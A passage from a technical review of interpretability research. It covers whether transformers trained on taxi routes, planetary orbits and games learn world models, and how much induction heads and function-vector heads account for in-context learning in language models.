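A second test, for distinction, uses routes that end in different states. It measures how many of the continuations that are valid from only one of the two states the model tells apart correctly. The results were:

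| Training data | Legal next move | Intersection recovered by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict because a pair has to pass 1,500 checks if the continuations have 50 tokens each. A model that failed one check in 2,000, independently each time, would pass them all for only $0.9995^{1500} = 47\%$ of pairs. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one token ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%. The score therefore depends on both how reliable the model is over a long ride and whether it recognizes that two routes lead to the same place.

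They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their procedure kept the real intersections and used real streets, adding a false street only when a route included an illegal move. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from valid routes with moves changed at random, at the model's error rate. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's errors were more than occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

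Detours made the models less reliable. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's move with the legal move that it gave the lowest probability. The shortest-route model completed only 66% of its trips when they replaced 1% of its moves, and only 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model was much more robust, but it still completed only 51% of its trips when they replaced 75% of its moves.

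Random data also produced better results in the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

### Finding the map inside the model

Random changes to a route poorly imitate the errors of a driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about the current location. That driver will make moves that are legal at a different location, so a map drawn from such routes could look incoherent even though the driver's own map is correct.

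Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection $v$, they averaged the residual stream over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

This gave them 4,516 intersection directions. By comparing the residual stream at layer 18 of 48 with these averages, they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The probe in the original study had already recovered the position accurately, so the more important new evidence comes from changing that position.

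Suppose intersections X and T are each one move from the destination, which is north of X but east of T. The taxi is at X, so the model should predict "N". The researchers then edit the residual stream at layer 11:

$$\tilde h = h - 1.5\,u_X + 1.5\,u_T.$$

If the model uses this information to choose its move, it should now predict "E". In 200 such tests, the prediction changed to the right move for T 93% of the time. This never happened without the edit, and it happened 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

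Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned the streets between intersections. They inserted an intersection's direction, fed the model a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes also identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases when tested on starting intersections that had not been used to fit them.

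The two tests can give conflicting results. In a smaller model, the insertion test score fell late in training, while probe accuracy and the model's navigation improved. The 76.6% is therefore a rough measure of how much of the street map the model contains.

The model also encodes the direction of the destination in a plane of its activations, with a median error of 18 degrees. The researchers call this plane a goal compass. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi generally went that way. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of trips that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

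The current position and the direction of the goal therefore pass both tests for a world model, recovery and use. A map alone isn't enough for navigation. Without the compass, the model still follows the streets but often fails to reach the goal.

The model tracks its position using positions it stored at earlier steps. On rides of about 30 moves, removing these stored positions reduced the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while keeping only the last six gave 91.7%. The correct position is already available at layer 18, so the model can't be advancing it by only one move per layer. It probably combines several moves at once, somewhat like the networks that simulate automata, but the study does not trace which heads and MLPs do this.

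### Why a good map can produce bad routes

The 4,516 intersection directions mostly lie in 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.67). Activity along the correct intersection's direction therefore also shows up along the directions of wrong ones.

If the model represents the true intersection with strength $w$, a wrong intersection with cosine similarity $c$ gets a signal of $cw$. The wrong intersection becomes the most active only if noise makes up the difference, $(1-c)\,w$. This difference is about 150 at a strength of 450, which is typical of routes that cause no trouble, but only 56 at a strength of 170. Noise of 50 to 90 along a typical direction is common, and with thousands of wrong intersections, some will get more than that.

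Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and the positions stored at earlier steps can help it recover.

The signal for the true position is especially weak when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. This rarely happens in the training data, where the median distance from origin to destination is 9 moves, compared with 32 in the test that produced the incoherent map.

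When they repeated that test, the model reached the destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of all states but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. In ordinary rides, such states make up 0.1%.

Detours put the taxi in the same situation, because the least likely legal move usually leads away from the destination. A single forced move did not immediately disrupt the position signal, but many in a row produced long, unusual rides on which the signal weakened.

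To test whether a weak signal and noise cause the errors, the researchers edited the activations just before illegal moves. Removing the noise or strengthening the signal for the true position greatly reduced the probability of an illegal move. In the detour test, random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of that probability.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model's activations identified the correct intersection where both routes ended. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the furthest. A low score therefore does not show that the model is wrong about where two routes meet.

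A high score can also mislead, because a model can pass the test by giving two routes the same wrong continuations. Very early in its training, the smaller model scored 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its rides avoided illegal moves.

### How much of the criticism remains

These results answer the claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map, but its navigation is still unreliable. The researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move, so that the model constantly received its true position. Here is how much this helped:

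| Test | Original model | With its position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit did not bring the model close to perfect scores, so either losing track of the position was not the only problem or the edit did not fully correct it. Overlap between intersection directions explains only some of the errors. In 29% of the failures on long rides and 49% of those in the detour test, the direction for the most active wrong intersection barely overlapped with the direction for the true one, and the position signal had become very weak.

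The original study also reports similarly incoherent maps when the origins and destinations followed the training distribution, so unusually distant destinations cannot fully explain them. The two groups also define success differently. Vafa and colleagues require a model to accept every valid route and no others, and the random-walk model fails this test no matter how good its internal map is.

The criticism is strongest for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17% in the one trained with varied traffic. Both had a goal compass, which may explain how they found good routes with a poor map but failed after a few detours. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since the model trained with varied traffic processed more tokens in total than the random-walk model.

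A random walk reaches each intersection by many routes and leaves it in many directions, so knowing the right general direction isn't enough to predict the walk. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* reports a similar contrast between a model trained on exploration, which developed a coordinate system, and models trained to reach goals, which kept relying on the directions in the prompt.

The training objective also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller transformers on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. When random legal moves replaced 75% of the model's own, an ordinary model completed 85% of trips, compared with 74% for the original. A model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token completed 95%. This objective rewards a model for keeping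 in its current state everything it needs for the next step.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead also raised the figure to 95% but did not improve compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that multi-token prediction improved compression for models trained on shortest routes, so the benefit may depend on the data.

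None of these studies shows that induction heads produced the map. Ordinary induction would be a poor way to navigate, because the move that followed an earlier "N, N, E" is little help in determining which streets exist at another intersection. Matching on the computed position wouldn't be enough either, because a single ride covers only a tiny part of Manhattan and the weights have to supply the rest of the map. TaxiGPT is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn a world model by predicting tokens, but it doesn't support the claim that stacked matching heads build one.

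### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of the positions of its planets and star. The same short law, the law of gravity, generated every sequence, but the masses and orbits differed, so the model had to infer what it needed about them from the prompt.

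The model predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (an $R^2$ of 1 is an exact match). The researchers tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model a little further on a new task whose answers depended only on the true state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities. If the model had organized its knowledge around this state, it should have generalized in the same way to systems in similar states, but it generally didn't.

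They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison predictor that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

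Part of this task is unfair to a model that has only positions, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from its path. The mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, $F/m_1 = G\,m_2/r^2$. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. In another test, on our solar system, they removed the effect of the planet's mass by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, but the predictions were still poor.

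A more basic limitation is that this method tests what a model readily learns from further training. A model could use some structure to predict orbits but not draw on it when trained on a new task. The results are strong evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form that transfers to new tasks, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits.

The same study applied the probe to models of Othello and of a walker in a corridor. The models tended to treat states with the same legal next moves alike. TaxiGPT's intersection directions also group by legal moves, but they still distinguish nearly all the individual intersections. Such grouping is therefore not necessarily evidence against a full world model, although Vafa and colleagues see it that way.

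### Three assumptions that led to Newtonian forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what the orbit model was missing. They found that a transformer represented forces accurately only after they added three assumptions, none of which is about gravity.

The first is spatial smoothness. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a token with a random starting vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore started no more alike than those for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout of the coordinates from the token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates, which put nearby places close together from the start.

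Continuous coordinates caused another problem. When the model continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulated until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. The second assumption, spatial stability, addresses this. The researchers added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than tokens.

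The third assumption is temporal locality. The researchers allowed attention to reach only the two most recent positions, because Newton's law needs no more than that. For a short time step $\Delta$,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + \Delta^2 a_t, \qquad a_t = -\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3},$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position as a vector and $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Take a circular orbit with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.2$. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

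A model that can use the whole orbit has an alternative. It can work out the ellipse from earlier positions and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses. Linear probes suggest that the amount of history determines which description a model learns:

| Positions the model can use | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
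| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the longer history predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. Training for accuracy therefore favoured a description of the orbit that doesn't use Newton's law. In the cellular automata, by contrast, a model that gathered the wrong neighbours would have predicted badly, so training for accuracy pushed it towards the right structural prior. Training for accuracy doesn't single out the description that generates the data when other descriptions also predict well.

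The evidence for the Newtonian model is limited because it comes only from probes, which don't test whether the network uses the force. Rearranging the equation above shows that acceleration is nearly a linear combination of three successive positions, so a linear probe could recover most of the force from any layer that accurately represents the last two positions and the predicted next one.

The task was also easier than in the earlier study, because Liu and colleagues kept $GM$ at 1 in every sequence instead of varying the star's mass. If the mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict the third, because they don't determine how strongly gravity bends the path. A model would need a longer history to estimate the mass, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments a longer history led the model to fit ellipses.

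A transformer could also predict these orbits by matching. Each sequence lasted 20 units of time and the longest possible orbit took about 18, so every planet eventually began to repeat its path. An attention head could find the points on an earlier lap closest to the current position and average the positions that followed them. This fuzzy induction over space would need neither a force nor an explicit ellipse. Neither orbit study reports a test for it. Masking the matching points from earlier laps, as Kazemian and colleagues masked matching cells, would be one way to test it.

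## How much of language models' in-context learning induction heads explain

Language models trained on ordinary text also develop induction heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads produce most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size, because the heads can match similar contexts as well as identical ones. If this is right, a mechanism that researchers understand in small models explains much of what large models infer from a prompt.

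"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) examines 34 models, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which they call the token-loss difference.

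### A sudden change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, after the jump the models gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (comparing geometric means). The larger models were only 1–2% of the way through training when the jump happened.

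Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The models' predictions also changed in ways consistent with induction. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

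This coincidence in timing is the first of six arguments that Olsson and colleagues make. They acknowledge that a common cause could explain it. The models may learn at this point how to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads may be only one of the mechanisms that result. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each larger model, too few to time the changes precisely.

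The size of the jump is puzzling, because a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, both lower their loss by a similar amount. The token-loss difference therefore doesn't capture much of what large models do better, and similar scores don't mean that small and large models use the same mechanism.

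### Changing the architecture and removing heads

The second argument comes from an experiment that made induction easier to learn. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The head learns the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at "cat" in "the cat" is almost entirely the key for "the". A later "the" can then match that key and retrieve "cat", so the head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

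With this change, one-layer models also went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This helps to answer the worry about a common cause, at least for small models, because a one-layer model can't learn to combine heads from different layers but still improved once it could perform induction.

The third argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablating attention heads one at a time in small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because attention heads and MLPs may produce some of the in-context learning together. The paper includes no ablations of the larger models.

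In the ablations, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this damaged the model's ordinary predictions, leaving more for the context to correct. A larger difference can therefore reflect poor predictions early in the text rather than good use of context.

### Heads that match on meaning

Copying repeated phrases is a small part of what people do with language models. The fourth argument is that some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, which pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, also match words or phrases that are similar but not identical.

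One of them translates. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the head's attention moves back and forth in the earlier versions to follow differences in word order. It raises the probability of the correct translation on average, but not for every word. Its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output.

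Another head matches on combinations of categories. The prompt contained lines such as "April frog: 0", "January kiwi: 1", "purple snake: 2" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if it had been spread evenly over all the earlier digits. The head often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to a different category.

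To do this, the head needs information about both words at the colon, which earlier layers must have put there. This suggests composition, but the researchers did not trace the earlier steps or remove the head to see whether the model's answers changed. Like the rhyme-matching head that Luger and colleagues found, this head shows that fuzzy matching occurs in large models, but not how much of their in-context learning depends on it.

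The two remaining arguments are less direct. One is that the same circuit could match on abstract features if earlier layers supply them. The other is that small and large models change in such similar ways during training that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation. Olsson and colleagues warn against extrapolating too confidently, because large models have room for many other combinations of heads.

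They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A rating of "medium" seems generous for the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. The study did no ablations on large models, and its scores for in-context learning were nearly the same for large models as for small ones.

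### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing induction-head ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured in-context learning by accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt, not by the token-loss difference. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with averages. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

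In one task, the model had to label sequences of letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B, with ten examples for the first two tasks and 20 for the last:

| Task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
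|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word categories, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word categories, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Removing 3% of the heads brought the model's accuracy at recognizing repeated letters close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The effects were generally smaller in InternLM2-20B. Removing the top 3% of its heads lowered its accuracy on repeated letters from 88.1% to 72.5%, while removing random heads lowered it to 84.1%.

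The two-label word task is also evidence for fuzzy matching. If the question was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey", so the model couldn't use an earlier appearance of the same fruit. Some of the induction heads attended from a fruit to words that had followed other fruits.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked their attention from each token to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and more in InternLM2-20B. At the final colon, however, it blocks all the earlier labels, so a head that read the labels without matching anything would also have failed. The test therefore shows that the heads need to read the labels, but not that they find them by matching.

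The researchers measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. Removing the 1% of heads ranked highest for induction from Llama-3-8B cut this improvement by 63.8% on classifying sentences as subjective or not, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, removing the induction heads made the model less accurate with ten examples than with none. On detecting hate speech, though, removing induction heads reduced the improvement no more than removing random heads did.

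*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a speech model that read a sentence aloud after examples of written sentences with recordings. Removing the top induction heads eliminated the model's ability to learn this task from the examples. Reading aloud is a form of copying from one medium to another, so the task suits induction heads.

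### Heads that carry the task

Suppose a prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, tall:". An induction head can find the earlier answers, but copying "cold" or "small" doesn't help. To output "short", the model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give the opposite, then apply it to "tall". Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues separately found that a language model can represent such a task as a vector, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

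Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

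$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar a$ is the head's average output. A high score means that the head's output contains information about the task that can replace the missing examples.

In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads by this score were among the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But in most of the models, the function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the top 10% of induction heads is therefore likely to remove some important function-vector heads too.

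When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even with the top induction heads left in place. The difference between the effects of removing each type grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two types mattered about equally.

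The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

### How far the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt comes from their using different measures of in-context learning. Induction heads can produce most of the improvement in a model's predictions over the course of a text, while function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples.

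This does not explain why Crosbie and Shutova reached such a different conclusion, since they also measured few-shot accuracy. Model size does not explain it either. Their models were larger than any Yin and Steinhardt tested, so induction heads should have been less important in them, given the trend with size.

One likely reason is the type of task. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer was one of a few labels already in the prompt, so finding a similar example and copying its label worked well. Yin and Steinhardt say that the answers in their tasks did not appear in the prompt. Song and colleagues' ablations fit this explanation, since removing induction heads hurt performance much more when arbitrary symbols replaced familiar category names.

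The other likely reason is that the two types of head overlap. Crosbie and Shutova did not protect function-vector heads, so some of the damage they found may come from heads that belong to both types. Their attention-blocking experiment suggests that much of the damage came from losing access to earlier labels, but it did not separate the two types either. Repeating the Foo and Bar tasks while protecting function-vector heads would test how much the overlap matters.

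Yin and Steinhardt's protected ablations measure what each type of head contributes on its own, so they can understate the importance of heads that belong to both types. Removing the heads that are only induction heads could also have a small effect because other heads compensate for them.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Function-vector heads may depend on induction heads to develop, even if they do most of the few-shot learning in a finished model. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads. They speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector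 mechanism.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between induction heads and in-context learning by training two models with a billion parameters each. They trained one in the ordinary way. For the other, they left the second token of a pair out of the loss whenever that pair had already occurred in the text. If "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs", for example, the model gained nothing by predicting it after a later "Mrs". The exclusions covered 31.7% of the training tokens.

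After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was 93.7% accurate at repeating random tokens, while the model with exclusions was only 13.3% accurate. Excluding the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop came from the lack of practice at copying, not from the smaller amount of training. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Only one head did in the model with exclusions, which showed no sudden transition.

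The model with exclusions still learned tasks from examples. This is how the two models did, on average, across 34 tasks with five examples each:

| Prompts | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs excluded from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer may appear among the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The right answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some standard tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The ordinary model did worse when the examples didn't include the right answer. On tasks that required a new answer, a strong tendency to copy seems to have hurt performance.

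Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the model with exclusions and remained important for the tasks. This is evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can begin only after induction heads suddenly form. It doesn't show that a model needs no induction heads, because some weaker prefix matching remained. The accuracies were also low, and the main comparison used one training run for each model, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

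Şahin and colleagues also calculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying a repeated pair. On these tokens, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and it improved about as much as the model with exclusions. The transition Olsson and colleagues discovered is therefore mainly a change in how well models copy. Their explanation of it was largely right, but it explains less of in-context learning in general than they had hoped.

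### Induction heads that choose between matches

Copying is also harder when the same token has several continuations in one text, as it often does. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether induction heads can choose the right continuation.

They built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders. Suppose the chunks are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and the text puts them together at random. The model has just read the first two tokens of "c b a", so the next token is "a". An ordinary induction head looks for earlier copies of "b", but "c" follows "b" in two of the three chunks. Matching on more of the context helps:

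| Tokens the head matches | Weight on "a" (correct) | Weight on "c" |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| c b | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The last three tokens | 1 | 0 |

These are the expected shares in a long text where all three chunks are equally common. The pair "c b" is still ambiguous because it also occurs when "b c a" follows "a b c", but the token before the pair resolves the ambiguity.

In the experiments, each chunk had eight random tokens from the model's vocabulary, in one of four orders. A harder version arranged shorter chunks into larger ones, so predicting the start of a chunk required recognizing the larger pattern. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone.

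The models' induction heads in earlier layers spread their attention over all the tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Some in later layers, which Saanum and colleagues call adaptive induction heads, learned as the prompt went on to attend to the tokens from the right kind of chunk. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely damaged the third's, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

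The weights don't change while the model reads a prompt, so adaptive heads must get the information they need from earlier layers. Saanum and colleagues used linear probes to predict from a head's output whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before. The probes were more than 90% accurate for several heads, which they named context-matching heads. Some of these attended to the previous token, and others to several preceding tokens. Information about the larger chunks appeared in later layers than information about the smaller ones, as we would expect if the model builds the larger from the smaller.

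The most informative test removed a single context-matching head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This head attended to the previous token, and the next layer contained an adaptive induction head. After the removal, the adaptive induction head still found tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose those from the right chunk. If the removed head had only supplied the tag that ordinary induction needs, the later head should have stopped finding these tokens. Removing all the context-matching heads also sharply reduced the accuracy of the models' predictions, much more than removing other heads did.

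This is the clearest case of composed induction in large language models because the experiment separates finding the matches from choosing among them. A later induction head made the choice using information from one earlier head, and something else in the network must have provided the basic tag. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations show that induction heads matter, but not what they receive from other heads. Olsson and colleagues' heads for translation and categories seem to do something more abstract, but nobody has traced their inputs in this way.

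The model might not represent which kind of chunk it is in. Several previous-token heads in succession can carry a longer stretch of context, so the model could just be matching long strings of tokens, as the n-gram heads in Akyürek and colleagues' models do. The probes don't rule this out, because they only test whether two neighbouring chunks are the same. A stronger test would insert the context from one kind of chunk while the model reads another, and check whether the induction head switches to matches that fit the inserted context.

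Saanum and colleagues also tested sentences in which a word had two possible continuations. In one text, the writer saw the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The text then mentioned the Alamo again and ended in "San". An adaptive head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended to both about equally. The pattern held across 32 prompts. Choosing correctly requires connecting the Alamo with San Antonio, so matching the last few tokens isn't enough. But the researchers did not remove the context-matching heads in this test, so we don't know whether the same circuit makes the choice.

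### Models that copy or repeat their layers

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how engineers build it. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models that each apply 36 layers and learned from the same 100 billion tokens:

- The ordinary model, with about 3 billion parameters, had all 36 layers from the start.
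- The depth-grown model started with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers copied four layers from the middle and inserted the copies, which then trained separately.
- The looped model applied one block of eight layers twice. It had only 28 different layers and therefore fewer parameters.

Copying layers also copied the induction heads inside them. The 12 strongest induction heads in the finished depth-grown model came from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of those 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. In the looped model, strong induction heads appeared at the same places in both passes through the repeated block.

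Kapl and colleagues then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, protecting overlapping heads as Yin and Steinhardt did. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's distinction in a new set of models. But removing larger shares of the induction heads lowered both measures more in the depth-grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

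The effect also depended on position in the text. When the researchers removed 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. Late in the text, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads in the depth-grown and looped models. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important throughout.

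The looped and depth-grown models both had a larger token-loss difference than the ordinary model, partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. The looped model's loss was still higher at the end of the text, so its larger difference does not mean it predicted better overall. The depth-grown model caught up with the ordinary model around the 1,000th token and overtook it. It was also about seven percentage points more accurate on school mathematics problems when the prompt included eight examples.

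In a smaller experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained models to label handwritten characters, which they could do either by memorising the labels or by looking them up in the prompt's examples. As training continued, depth-grown and looped models kept more of their ability to use the prompt than an ordinary model of the same depth did, but they were worse at recalling labels from memory. Gibson and colleagues found a similar competition between memorising Markov chains and inferring them.

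Kapl and colleagues did not test whether the copied heads feed into one another. If they do, several layers of induction heads could perform the repeated lookups in $k$-hop induction, where each head uses what the last one found. But the heads may instead perform the same matching several times, which would make the model rely on them more without making its inferences deeper.

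## Language models reading random walks on a grid of words

The hidden structure in a random walk on a grid of words is geometric, unlike that of the sequences Saanum and colleagues gave language models. The grid's layout can also be new in every prompt. Between 2025 and 2026, several research groups used such walks to argue about whether a language model infers a map from the prompt or only recalls which words appeared side by side.

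### A grid appears in the activations

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid. A walker starts somewhere on the grid and moves at each step to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. The prompt lists only the words the walker visits, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera".

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy at each step was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid. Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.2. The model's accuracy rose as the walk went on, and in a later replication it reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

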